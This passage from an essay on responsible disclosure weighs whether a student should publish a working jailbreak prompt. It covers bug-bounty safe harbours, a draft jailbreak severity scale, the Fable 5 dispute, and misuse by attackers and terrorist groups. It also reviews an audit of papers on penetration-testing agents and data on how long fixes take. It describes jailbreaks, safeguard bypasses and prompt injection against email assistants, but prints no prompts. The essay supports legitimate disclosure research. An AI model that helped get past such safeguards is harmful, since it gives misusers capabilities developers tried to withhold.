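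Fear of lawsuits may also affect how companies respond. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid documenting its models' risks because the record could help someone prove negligence. A company with that worry would rather not acknowledge a jailbreak report. This could explain SpaceXAI's silence, but so could an overworked safety team, and there's no direct evidence for either.

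### Legal risk and safe harbours

The most likely penalty for breaking the usage policies is a closed account, which could stop Lena's thesis halfway through. A company could also claim that she broke her contract or, less plausibly, a law against computer misuse. Such a claim might fail, but a student can't easily afford to defend against it.

A safe harbour may cover legal action but not account closures. In its public bounty policy of 7 May 2026, Anthropic promises not to pursue legal action over research that follows its rules, but the safe-harbour clause doesn't mention closing accounts. Anthropic alone decides whether a researcher has acted in good faith, and its promise can't bind another company, a prosecutor or Lena's university.

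The rules fit the search for software bugs better than they fit Lena's work. Researchers must create any test accounts with a HackerOne email address, and Lena may have used her own. They must not exploit a flaw any further than is necessary to prove it exists. One successful answer might be enough for a bug report, but Lena needed 100 trials to measure how often her prompt worked. Since jailbreaks are outside the bounty's scope, she can't be certain that the safe harbour protects her even if she follows every rule.

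Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, leaves the same doubt. Adversarial testing of models is outside its scope, yet Anthropic welcomes reports of jailbreaks by email. It would be odd for a company to invite a report and then sue the sender, and a court might take that into account. But Lena would be relying on the company's good sense, because the policy contains no clear promise not to sue.

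Piao and colleagues found a safe-harbour clause in 67% of the policies that mention AI, compared with 18% of those that don't. This is encouraging, but the same problem applies, because a clause that protects testing "in accordance with this policy" may not help someone whose testing the policy excludes. Lena should check the policy's scope before she relies on its safe harbour.

Researchers have been trying to close this gap. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues call for wider protection, as do Piao and colleagues, who also recommend that companies without a reporting channel include a safe harbour when they create one. Transluce's policy puts some pressure on developers, because those without a safe harbour may get no warning before Transluce publishes. HackerOne's policy records now have a separate entry for an AI safe harbour, which suggests that the company no longer considers the ordinary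 one sufficient. The entry for Anthropic's May 2026 policy is blank, which may mean only that nobody has filled it in, but testers cannot rely on a blank entry for protection.

### What a student outside the programmes can do

Anthropic accepts jailbreaks by email and lets researchers report similar flaws to other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore slightly overstate the problem when they write that a researcher who can't join a private bounty, or won't sign its NDA, has nowhere safe to report a CBRN jailbreak directly to a developer. But an emailed report earns no bounty, and the sender can't be sure of legal protection. At companies without a suitable address, Barton-Cooper and Gleave have had to contact staff they knew personally, which most students can't do.

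Lena should begin with a short message that describes the problem but leaves out the prompt. She can ask who should receive the full text, whether the company objects to her testing and whether any conditions apply to her thesis. Anthropic's two policies give different email addresses for jailbreaks, so she should use the address in the May 2026 policy and could copy in the older one. If her finding concerns hacking with Fable 5, the open cyber channel is a better choice because its terms allow her to publish once she and Anthropic agree on the timing.

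Lena should read the publication rules before she sends the full prompt anywhere. In its public bounty policy, Anthropic asks researchers not to reveal even the existence of a vulnerability to a third party until they receive written confirmation. Taken literally, this rule would stop her from telling her own supervisor. It's unclear whether it covers a jailbreak that she reports by email, since jailbreaks are outside the bounty. Her first message should therefore name her supervisor and examiners as people who already know or will need to know, and give the date she plans to publish the result.

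If a company has no suitable channel or doesn't reply, Lena can take the report to CERT/CC, directly or through FLARE-AI. Both routes keep the prompt out of public view without making her join a private programme. She should also save the dates of her messages and any replies. This record would help show that she acted in good faith if the company later objected to her testing, and she could publish it if the company ignored her.

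People who want to test models with permission can also enter contests. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Gray Swan is offering $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak models from leading developers. The contest might suit a student who is still choosing a project. It is less useful to Lena, who already has a prompt and a thesis deadline, and she would need to check whether the rules let her publish her findings.

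People other than the author may also be able to report a prompt that has already been published. Since May 2025, Anthropic has accepted reports of universal jailbreaks found on public platforms or forums, if the jailbreaks draw out information about biological threats. A librarian or another student who found such a prompt in a thesis could send it to the company without having tested it.

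## Does publication help people misuse models?

Supporters of the four views disagree partly because they make different guesses about how much harm publication does. If a printed prompt gives misusers nothing new, Lena may as well print hers, and the embargoes, committees and NDAs protect nobody. If it helps them a great deal, a few researchers' wish to repeat her tests can hardly justify printing the prompt in an appendix.

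Whether publication helps people misuse models depends on what they could already do without it. Suppose a man with little technical skill wants a chatbot to write a program that steals passwords. Without Lena's thesis, he can try jailbreaks from public websites, download an open-weight model that seldom refuses, or search for an existing program. The thesis helps him only if it gets him further than any of these would, or gets him there with less effort. An alarming answer from the chatbot or a high number of downloads is not enough to establish this. Testing it properly would mean comparing people who have the prompt with similar people who have only the alternatives. Nobody seems to have done this for a prompt from a paper.

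The result would also depend on the reader's skill. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to CNAS. Lena's appendix would be of little use to a team that skilled, but more useful to the man who wants to steal passwords.

### What misusers can already get

People have been sharing jailbreaks publicly for nearly as long as chatbots have been public. In *"Do Anything Now"*, Xinyue Shen and colleagues (2024) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that had circulated online between December 2022 and December 2023. Five of them worked in about 95% of attempts on the OpenAI models of the time, and the oldest of those five had been online for more than 240 days.

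The models in that study are long out of date, so the study is useful mainly as history. It somewhat supports the case for full publication, because a student's appendix would have added one prompt to more than a thousand. But it also weakens the argument that publicity makes companies act. Anyone at OpenAI could have found the oldest prompt for eight months, and it still worked. Sending it directly to the company, as coordinated disclosure requires, would at least have meant that OpenAI couldn't claim not to have seen it.

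Open-weight models are now a more serious alternative for people who want to misuse AI. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai that can build complete software attacks without human help. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. The team works for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has a commercial reason to stress this contrast. However, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

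If the open-weight model GLM-5.3 can already do what a misuser wants, a new jailbreak for an equally capable hosted chatbot adds little. This is probably the best evidence for publishing in full, at least for hacking prompts. The evidence is weaker when the hosted chatbot is more capable, because the jailbreak gives access to capabilities that GLM-5.3 lacks. It also isn't evidence about biology, where a misuser may not have an equally good substitute.

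### Scoring a jailbreak before and after publication

Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) in July 2026, which covers only hacking. An assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes, two for what it gives an attacker and two for how soon it could cause real harm.

Capability gain is how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what already available tools and information allow. A jailbreak gets the top score if it produces expert-level work, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences. The score falls if the model produces many wrong answers that only an expert could identify. Breadth is the number of different targets or tasks the technique works on, and a technique that finds only one specific flaw scores zero for breadth.

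Ease of weaponisation is how little work and skill an attacker needs to mount an attack once they know the technique. Discoverability is how easily they can learn the technique. A public technique gets the highest discoverability score, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. Techniques that testers could find with a standard amount of effort score in between (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

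Capability gain is worth up to four points and each of the other axes up to two, for a maximum of ten, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *Anthropic造了套AI越狱「刑法」！你的请求，四种死法* (2026). The total sets an initial level, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

Assessors may raise the initial level but not lower it. They might raise it because the jailbreak is worse when combined with another, or because nobody can fix it soon. The second reason seems to fit a prompt that works on downloaded copies of an open-weight model. But if the capability gain is zero, scoring stops at once and the jailbreak is CJS-0, even if it is public and anyone can use it.

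In a hypothetical case, a student finds a technique that gets a chatbot to help with several kinds of hacking. The technique usually takes a few tries, and the chatbot's answers save a competent hacker some time. The student first tells only the developer, then posts the technique in her university's repository.

| Axis | Maximum | Held by a trusted reporter | Posted in a repository |
|---|---|---|---|
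| Capability gain | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Breadth | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ease of weaponisation | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Discoverability | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 5 | 7 |

Publication changes only the discoverability score, but those two points out of ten could move the technique up a level. Mitchell reports that one of Anthropic's examples, a publicly shared prompt that turns off safety behaviour across many hacking tasks, rates CJS-4.

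In the example, all three alternatives are better than printing the prompt. Discoverability stays at zero whether the developer, an archive or a bounty programme holds the text, provided that nobody leaks it. The example therefore doesn't help an author choose among them.

The scale also separates two claims that authors tend to conflate when they say a prompt adds nothing new. ADVERSA claimed that the approaches were widely known, which would mean that discoverability was already at its maximum and publication could not raise it. Another paper might claim that the chatbot's answers contain nothing an attacker couldn't get elsewhere, which is a claim about capability gain. Either claim can be true without the other. For example, a widely known prompt may still produce a dangerous answer that an attacker couldn't get elsewhere.

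The draft is less helpful to an author deciding how much detail to print, because it gives the maximum score to any technique that is already public and doesn't distinguish a general description from text that a reader can paste into a chatbot. CNAS's proposed measure does make that distinction. The AI bug-bounty programme 0DIN uses a score that doesn't depend on availability, so Tomas's prompt would score the same whether or not it was published. According to 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, 40% of the score depends on how many vendors and models the jailbreak affects, 30% on how many subjects it works for, and 30% on how dangerous the answers are.

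### How a score can fall over time

Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021, to show why timing matters. Its hypothetical jailbreak gets a model to find the flaw at that time, when no other tool could. According to 新智元, the jailbreak would rate CJS-4 if an ordinary user stumbled on it, and CJS-2 if an expert tester needed elaborate prompts to get the same result. A jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell today rates CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

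This is consistent with the rule about the floor, which limits what assessors can do with a score they have just calculated. The Log4Shell example compares assessments made years apart. The model does the same thing each time, but by the last assessment the attacker no longer needs it.

The example supports restricting a prompt for a while rather than withholding it forever. The archive that holds the DNA-screening data already provides for releasing material as the risk falls, and a jailbreak archive could do the same. But a prompt may not get safer with age. Public tools could catch up with Log4Shell because it is a single flaw, whereas a universal jailbreak's capability gain may rise if it also works on next year's stronger model. Retesting a prompt before release is therefore safer than ending an embargo automatically after two years.

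### The dispute over Fable 5

The draft scale came out of the dispute over the Claude Fable 5 jailbreak that Amazon's researchers reported. Their technique made the model identify software flaws that its safeguards should have stopped it from looking for. On 12 June 2026, three days after the model's release, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

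CNAS reports that the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. The administration said the report had come from a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic said in a statement that day that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company said it had seen only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the technique had turned up a few minor, already known flaws. It disagreed that such a finding was reason to withdraw a product from hundreds of millions of people.

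Anthropic's claim that weaker models could do the same work rests on its own tests. The Amazon researchers had also got Fable 5 to demonstrate how an attacker could exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who had criticised NDAs for bug hunters, read the government's copy of the report at Anthropic's request and said the company was not paying her, according to a reporter quoted in Willison (2026). Willison also quotes an argument that the prompts were defensive requests, which a model can't refuse without getting worse at fixing bugs.

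The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Bove (2026) calls the outcome a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

新智元 applies the draft scale to the Amazon finding and gets CJS-0. That may well be right, but Anthropic drafted the scale during the dispute, and the scale's rule about zero capability gain leads to the conclusion Anthropic had already argued for. The score also depends heavily on which other tools the assessor treats as available.

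The report did not come from a thesis, a preprint or any other grey literature, so the episode is no evidence that publishing a prompt causes harm. It does show how hard grading can be, since a government and a leading AI company, both with expert staff, could not agree on whether one finding justified taking a model offline. Lena's supervisor has much less chance of grading her appendix correctly. The case gives some support to reporting through a developer's programme, but only if the criteria are public and someone independent can review the decision, because reporting privately did not prevent a dispute here.

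### Where attackers get their prompts

Attackers sometimes copy jailbreaks they find online. Computer Weekly reports that in early 2025 Google's threat researchers described a "handful" of cases in which attackers tried publicly known prompts on the company's Gemini chatbot, without success. In one case, a state-backed group pasted public prompts into the chat.

That failure gives some support to full publication, because it suggests that a company can block prompts once they are widely known. But the attackers may have picked old prompts that Google had had plenty of time to study, whereas Lena's prompt would be most dangerous in the first days after her thesis appeared. The finding therefore supports coordinated disclosure at least as much, because early notice would let the company block the prompt before anyone could copy it.

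Later reports describe attackers who write their own prompts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes groups linked to China and North Korea that invented cover stories to get help finding software flaws. It also examines Android malware that carries its own prompt for getting past a model's filters. Attackers who can do this probably don't need the prompts in a student's appendix, though those might save them some time.

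Others buy a finished service. Google reported in February 2026 that some underground sellers advertise independent AI models but secretly use jailbroken commercial ones. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a Russian-speaking seller who built a commercial hacking tool this way. According to the security company ZeroFox, another Russian-speaking hacker claimed on an underground forum on 10 June 2026, the day after the release of Fable 5, to have bypassed some of its restrictions, and shared a file with the method. The hacker may have exaggerated, since people on such forums have reputations to build.

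Both sides can cite these markets. Someone who wants full publication can argue that one more prompt in a repository hardly matters when misusers can get jailbreaks elsewhere. An opponent can reply that nobody would pay for a jailbreak if good free ones were easy to find, so a free one that works must be useful to misusers. This reply seems stronger for a new universal jailbreak than for a prompt that resembles dozens already online. It is a reason to restrict access to a working prompt, or to report it to a developer that pays enough to compete with an underground buyer.

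Attackers also read public technical material that honest people wrote. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw attackers experiment with a public GitHub project that lets an AI coding agent learn from more than 85,000 past vulnerability cases taken from a Chinese bug-bounty platform. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who appear to have collected bug-bounty reports to scout particular targets. It also notes that free hacking frameworks now provide much of the automation that a suspected state-sponsored group used in 2025.

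That material suggests that attackers might look in a university repository, although none of it was a jailbreak from a paper. Authors also have more reason to withhold working code than findings, because the attackers in these cases were looking for things they could use immediately.

Anthropic picked the most notable and novel cases for its report, so the cases don't indicate what share of misusers rely on public prompts. In one case, a hacktivist ran a campaign against European political organisations for a month using only stolen keys, the codes that give paying customers access to a model. Closing the account of someone who pastes in Lena's prompt may therefore not stop them for long, since they could switch to stolen keys.

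### What the Boko Haram interviews add

The most detailed account of how a violent group learned to jailbreak chatbots comes from Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that both factions used several commercial chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The factions' uses included planning attacks and building more powerful explosives.

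The fighters described learning from foreign jihadists who came to one faction's camps between 2023 and 2025, handed out laptops and taught commanders how to prompt and jailbreak AI models. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that one session brought together around 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. A former member told Juelich that the trainers projected the process onto a big screen, according to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*. The group also set up dedicated AI units.

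Supporters of full publication can fairly point out that keeping prompts out of theses would not have stopped that training. However, the commanders needed instructors to travel to their camps, which suggests they were the kind of users a ready-made prompt helps most. A working prompt in a searchable repository might have replaced part of a lesson. On balance, the interviews support restricting access to prompts that would be new to such a group, though they also show that restrictions on researchers can do little about teaching within it.

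Juelich's evidence comes from people's memories, not records of their chats, so it's difficult to know how much the jailbreaks improved on what the fighters could already do, or where the trainers first got them. The trainers may have written the prompts themselves, copied them from a website or adapted an academic example.

None of the cases from Google, Anthropic or Nigeria involved a prompt traced to a thesis or preprint. Public prompts have clearly reached attackers, but there is no comparable evidence for academic ones. This is only weak support for publishing, because an academic prompt could reach a misuser through a forum that had copied it, or through someone who had used an AI agent to rebuild an attack from its paper. By then, neither the misuser nor the chatbot's developer might know where the prompt came from.

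### Records that could trace misuse to a paper

Investigators could link the forged French bank cards to the 2010 Cambridge paper because they had the cards and could match the method. The equivalent for Lena's thesis would be a record of someone pasting her prompt into a chatbot and asking for harmful help. Normally only the company that runs the chatbot would have such a record.

The company would also need to compare dates. If the same wording appeared in harmful conversations before the thesis went online, the thesis could not have been the source. If it appeared only afterwards, publication would be a likely cause, whether the misuser found the thesis or a copy on a forum. Two people can invent similar prompts, but they are unlikely to write several hundred identical words, including the same spelling mistake.

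Lena could make the match more informative by giving each recipient a slightly different version of the prompt. Developer A's copy might contain one harmless synonym, developer B's another, and her examiners' a third. If one version later appeared in an attack, she would know which copy had leaked. She would have to check that the changes didn't affect the success rate, and the method would fail if a misuser rewrote the prompt.

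Developers already keep some of the records they would need. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude assesses each conversation right after it responds. Claude records whether the conversation includes a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, whether it refused, how urgently a person should review the conversation, and a one-sentence explanation. On Fable 5, the system caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones.

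Such flags alone can't measure the effect of a thesis. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful. In a million conversations, the system would catch about 78 of the 100 harmful ones but also flag roughly 10,000 harmless ones. The assessment that Zhang and colleagues describe also doesn't identify where the user got the prompt. A developer that had Lena's text could search the flagged conversations for it and count the matches before and after publication.

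Such a search would have to start early, because Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days. If it first heard of the thesis six months after publication, many of the relevant conversations could be gone. This is a reason to tell developers before publication, even for an author who believes that printing the prompt will do no harm. The developer could then watch for the prompt from the day it appeared, and the author might find out whether that belief was correct.

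A repository's own records are less useful. A download log might list an internet address and a time, but it can't show what the reader did next, and most readers will have had an honest reason. A gated archive would have names and signed agreements, and so a short list of people to ask if the text leaked. This is a modest advantage of restricted access, and it may last only until an approved applicant passes the file on.

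For an open-weight model, there may be no record to search, because someone who runs Tomas's prompt on a downloaded copy of D's model sends nothing to D. Nobody will be able to tell whether the prompt came from Tomas's thesis unless the police seize the computer or the user later talks to a researcher, as Juelich's interviewees did.

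## Do academic authors report, and do reports lead to fixes?

A developer can search its records for Lena's prompt only if it knows that her thesis exists. Coordinated disclosure also depends on authors reporting and developers acting on those reports. One careful study examines whether authors report, though in a related field. The evidence on how developers respond comes mostly from single cases.

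### The audit of 54 papers

Happe and Cito, of TU Wien in Vienna, audited papers on AI agents that carry out penetration tests. They included a paper if its main contribution was a working agent that chose and executed attack steps, and if its authors had tried the agent out. They excluded benchmarks, chatbots that only give advice and tools that only write attack code.

On 8 June 2026 they searched Scopus, a large index of academic publications, and kept 35 of the 215 results. They also screened 186 papers that cite either of two early works, because many papers in this field exist only as preprints, which Scopus covers poorly. This added 19 papers, all preprints.

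The two researchers scored each of the 54 papers on eleven items drawn from the Menlo Report, a 2012 statement of ethical principles for computing research, and from the ethics rules of six security conferences. Happe coded all the papers, two AI models coded them again, and both researchers reviewed the disagreements. The researchers had co-written five of the papers they scored.

| Item | What the coders found in the 54 papers |
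|---|---|
| Ethics statement | 37 papers had one, 20 of them in a separate section |
| People affected | All named at least one group that would benefit, and 30 named two or more |
| Harms and benefits | 24 discussed both, and 4 of these weighed them and explained the decision to go ahead |
| Dual use | 31 acknowledged that attackers could use the work |
| Future models | 9 discussed them, and 2 of these said that better models would make misuse worse |
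| Safety of the experiment | 49 described precautions such as isolated test machines |
| Ethics review | 9 might have needed one but mentioned none, and a tenth reported a screening that found it unnecessary |
| New software flaws | 1 found some and told the vendors |
| Bypassed safeguards | 9 bypassed them and none mentioned telling the developer; 3 more chose a model with weaker safeguards |
| Release | 21 released code, 6 printed offensive prompts without the full code, 4 restricted release for security reasons, and 23 did not say |
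| Advice for defenders | 17 gave some, and 4 of these gave advice specific to AI attackers |

Thirty-one papers (57%) acknowledged dual use, but only eight (15%) reported a concrete countermeasure. Happe and Cito counted three kinds of action as concrete: telling a company about a flaw or bypass, restricting release for a stated security reason, and giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers.

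Under this strict definition, authors got no credit for keeping their code private without explaining why, or for giving only general security advice. The audit also includes the most generous count its authors could construct, which treats silence about code as caution and any laboratory precaution as a sign that the researchers understood the danger. On that count, 52 papers recognised the risk and 38 did something about it. The four-to-one gap therefore depends a good deal on the definition. But 15 of the 31 papers that acknowledged dual use offered no countermeasure, not even general advice.

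Papers that released code or offensive prompts acknowledged dual use more often than papers that didn't (19 of 27, compared with 12 of 27). The authors who released material may believe, as the Cambridge group did, that openness does more good than harm. If so, explaining dual use to Lena might not persuade her to drop her appendix.

### Why nobody mentioned reporting a bypass

The nine papers that describe bypassing a model's safeguards are the closest to Lena's situation. Happe and Cito suspect that researchers see a bypass as a by-product of getting their agent to work, and so don't consider it worth reporting. Researchers on three other papers did contact AI developers about dangerous abilities they had observed during testing. So at least some people in the field can reach a developer when a finding seems important enough.

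Others choose not to report. The *ADVERSA* preprint states that its author told no vendor because the approaches were already widely known, which at least gives readers a reason they can judge. Researchers may also have looked for somewhere to report and found that the developer's programme excluded jailbreaks.

The audit covers only what authors wrote down, and some of the nine groups may have emailed a developer without mentioning it. The sample is also small. Even if one in four such groups normally reported, there would be about an 8% chance of finding no reporters among nine. So it's very unlikely that most authors in this field report bypasses and say so, but a sizeable minority might.

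### Preprints compared with indexed papers

People who worry about prompts in grey literature often assume that peer review makes authors more careful. The audit allows a rough test of this because its 35 indexed papers were peer reviewed and its 19 preprints came from outside the index.

The preprints did better than the indexed papers on several items. Ethics statements, discussion of harms alongside benefits, and acknowledgement of dual use were each roughly one and a half times as common in the preprints. All four papers that restricted release were preprints, as were the three whose authors contacted AI developers and the one that reported software flaws to vendors. In 23% of the indexed papers and 21% of the preprints, researchers bypassed safeguards or chose a model with weaker ones.

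But 13 of the 19 preprints (68%) made code or offensive prompts public, compared with 14 of the 35 indexed papers (40%). For misuse, this difference matters more than the others, because a thoughtful ethics section doesn't stop anyone from copying published prompts.

None of the differences was statistically significant. If both groups released material at the same rate, chance would produce a gap in release rates at least as large as the observed one about 9% of the time, according to a standard test for small samples. With two fewer releases, the preprints' share would have fallen to 58%.

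The comparison therefore weakens the claim that authors behave worse in grey literature than in reviewed work. If review made authors more careful, those with indexed papers should have discussed ethics and told companies what they had found more often than those with preprints, but they didn't. This doesn't show that preprints are better. All 19 preprints cite one of two well-known papers, so their authors may follow the field's debates more closely than most. At least two of the indexed papers had also appeared as preprints, so the groups overlap.

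These findings don't settle the question for theses, because the sample contains none. Preprint authors often hope to publish at a conference later and expect reviewers to ask about ethics. Lena wants a grade, has probably never written an ethics section and may not submit the thesis anywhere else. But her supervisor reads every chapter and has a reputation to protect. The 54 papers can't show which influence is stronger.

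Someone could repeat the audit on a random sample of theses from several repositories. Publishing only the totals would be wise, since a list of theses that contain working jailbreaks would help misusers find them.

### What happened to authors who reported

One of the best-documented reports concerned a privacy flaw rather than a jailbreak. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) showed that someone watching a chatbot user's encrypted internet traffic could often work out the topic of the conversation. The observer can't read the words, but chatbots send their answers in small pieces whose size and timing give clues to the topic.

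The two researchers, both at Microsoft, began notifying companies in June 2025 and published in November. OpenAI and xAI dealt with the flaw in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other companies declined to fix it, and several never replied despite repeated messages.

McDonald and Bar Or say they notified 28 providers, but that figure may refer to models, since they tested 28 models and their results list only 11 companies. Four named fixes would be a poor result from 28 companies but a middling one from 11.

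The fixes were also partial. OpenAI and Microsoft began adding random text to each piece of an answer to disguise its length. In a test on one model hosted by Microsoft, this lowered the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%, where 100% is perfect. The researchers think the attack is probably no longer practical with current techniques, but an author who had promised to wait for a fix could reasonably have questioned whether this partial measure counted.

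They had advantages that Lena lacks. Microsoft's security response team helped them contact other companies. Those companies also had a stronger reason to fix the flaw than they would a jailbreak, because it exposed their own customers to surveillance.

xAI addressed Whisper Leak in August 2025, but when Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to its safety address in October, xAI sent only an automated reply, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. The two reports came from different senders, described different types of flaw and may have gone to different teams, so two cases aren't enough to tell which difference mattered. xAI may also have blocked the prompt without telling anyone. Even so, a reporter who hears nothing can't tell when publishing would be safe. Barton-Cooper separately decided not to release some research code because it contained a prompt that others could easily have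 turned into a universal jailbreak.

Earlier that year, a team at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev had also contacted several leading developers, through bug bounties and directly, about a universal jailbreak it had found (Fire, Elbazis and colleagues, 2025, *Dark LLMs*). Several companies didn't respond, and others said that jailbreaks were outside their bounty's scope and suggested another channel. The team doesn't say which company gave which answer, so readers can't check whether any of them later fixed the problem.

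The same case is also evidence against relying on publicity to get models fixed. Many of the models that Fire and colleagues tested were still vulnerable even though the main idea behind the jailbreak had been online for more than seven months.

Rivasseau (2026) reported a jailbreak to three developers. OpenAI replied within days, but Rivasseau got no meaningful feedback from Anthropic's reporting address and no reply from Google. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) describes an earlier academic report about a flaw in several companies' language systems. That report drew little response, and most of the companies did not fix the flaw at the time.

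A reply doesn't always lead to a fix either. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025) describes prompt injection attacks on AI email assistants, which its authors reported to 67 vendors. All four makers of software for building such assistants acknowledged the problem, but only 18 of the 63 companies with finished products did. The reports led to 16 entries in the public CVE list, yet the flaws remained unfixed when the paper appeared. Its authors left out the CVE numbers because they could have led attackers to the vulnerable products.

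### Reports that led to quick fixes

Some reports lead to quick fixes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the US government's CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on a person's behalf. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken over the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

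The British team's work is more relevant to jailbreaks. From May 2025 it looked for universal jailbreaks that got past OpenAI's biological safeguards, and it sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI fixed settings, changed how it enforced its policies and retrained some of its classifiers. The team then tested again, meeting with OpenAI about once a week. The team judged that the safeguards became substantially stronger and that, by the end, developing a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings.

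This is good evidence that jailbreak reports can improve safeguards. But the team had unreleased prototypes, OpenAI's internal guidance and regular contact with its engineers, and a student would have none of these. OpenAI also gives no dates for the individual jailbreak fixes.

Security companies can get quick responses too. Zenity, for example, disclosed a flaw to OpenAI on 4 June 2026. Townsend reports in SecurityWeek that OpenAI accepted the finding within a day, and it had fixed the flaw by 8 June. The flaw let an attacker run an unauthorised agent and receive the results by email, so it threatened OpenAI's own users, as the flaws in ChatGPT Agent did.

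The best evidence so far on how quickly jailbreaks get fixed is probably Anthropic's response to Amazon's finding about Claude Fable 5. Anthropic seems to have trained its new classifier in less than three weeks. But the US government had forced the model offline in the meantime, which gave the company a much stronger reason to hurry than an email from Lena would.

### Which cases people tell

These cases are not a random sample, and the public record could overrepresent failures. An author whose report got no answer has a reason to complain publicly and often no agreement that forbids it, while a tester whose report led to a fix may have signed an NDA that covers the whole exchange.

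Companies' own accounts may bias the evidence the other way, toward successful reports. OpenAI chose which examples to describe, and a security company benefits from showing that a large developer acted on its work. Academic authors may also mention a successful report to show that they behaved responsibly, and leave out one that led to nothing because it adds nothing to the paper. Because these biases run in different directions, counting the successes and failures would not give a reliable estimate of how often reports lead to fixes.

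The cases can still show that quick fixes and stronger safeguards are possible. Among the fixes with known dates, the quickest followed reports from a government body and a security company about dangers to the developer's own users. That pattern makes sense, but it is based on two cases.

Lena should therefore allow for the possibility that nobody replies. Reporting three months before her deadline would give her time to send a reminder, try another address and then ask CERT/CC for help. If she reported only a week before, she couldn't tell whether a reply was late or not coming.

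### How long fixes take

Much better figures exist for ordinary software. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,417 notices from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that reports flaws to vendors and gives them 120 days to fix them. For the flaws that vendors fixed, the median time from report to release was 96 to 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Google's median for outsiders' reports about its Chrome browser was 44 days in 2025.

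These times held fairly steady even as the number of publicly recorded flaws more than doubled in 2026. The Zero Day Initiative's latest quarterly median reached 148 days, the highest in the series, but that figure covers only six weeks and 28 fixes.

The yearly medians fall just below the programme's 120-day limit, and most vendors that Project Zero notifies meet its 90-day limit. This may mean that vendors take roughly as long as the reporter allows, which would support setting a deadline. But the two programmes may report different kinds of flaws to different companies, so the comparison is only suggestive.

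Whether a vendor fixes a flaw seems to depend partly on how the report arrives. Lbath and colleagues found that vendors fixed 93% of the flaws Project Zero reported from 2019 to 2021. Programmes that sent reports in bulk to outside maintainers had much lower fix rates, from 5% to 26%. By November 2026, maintainers had fixed 5% of the 3,216 flaws that Anthropic sent them directly and 25% of the 1,871 that an outside firm had reviewed first.

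The programmes differed in the software they examined, the severity of the flaws and the time maintainers had to respond, so the reporting method may not explain the whole gap. Sending one well-tested report would still be more sensible for Lena than sending a folder of 500 prompts.

Figures for AI products are scarcer. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) covers flaws in the servers that connect AI models to outside tools and data. When developers fixed a flaw, they took an average of 37.3 days from its first public report. The unfixed flaws had been public for an average of 92.3 days when the researchers stopped collecting data. About 62% of cases received a high-priority response, and 6% received no response.

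An average that covers only fixed flaws makes developers look faster than they are. Suppose ten companies receive a report. Six fix the flaw after 30 days, and four still haven't after 200. The average time for the six fixes is 30 days, but an author who published on day 60 would expose the users of the other four products. The Zero Day Initiative's medians have the same limitation. An author choosing a publication date would learn more from the share of flaws still open after 30, 90 and 180 days.

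Nobody seems to have published such figures for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want their proposed clearing house to publish the time to fix for each model. That would be a large improvement, but the figures would have to include reports that never led to a fix and use a common test of what counts as a fix.

Authors could start collecting this evidence themselves. Lena could publish the dates of her report and any reply, along with the prompt's success rates in her original tests and in a repeat shortly before she submits. If successes fell from 80 in 100 trials to 3, readers would know that the prompt had mostly stopped working without seeing its text. They wouldn't know whether her report caused the change, because the developer might have updated the model for other reasons. If the prompt still worked 80 times in 100, readers could see from the dates how long the company had had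 to act.

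## Who could check student work and preprints before release?

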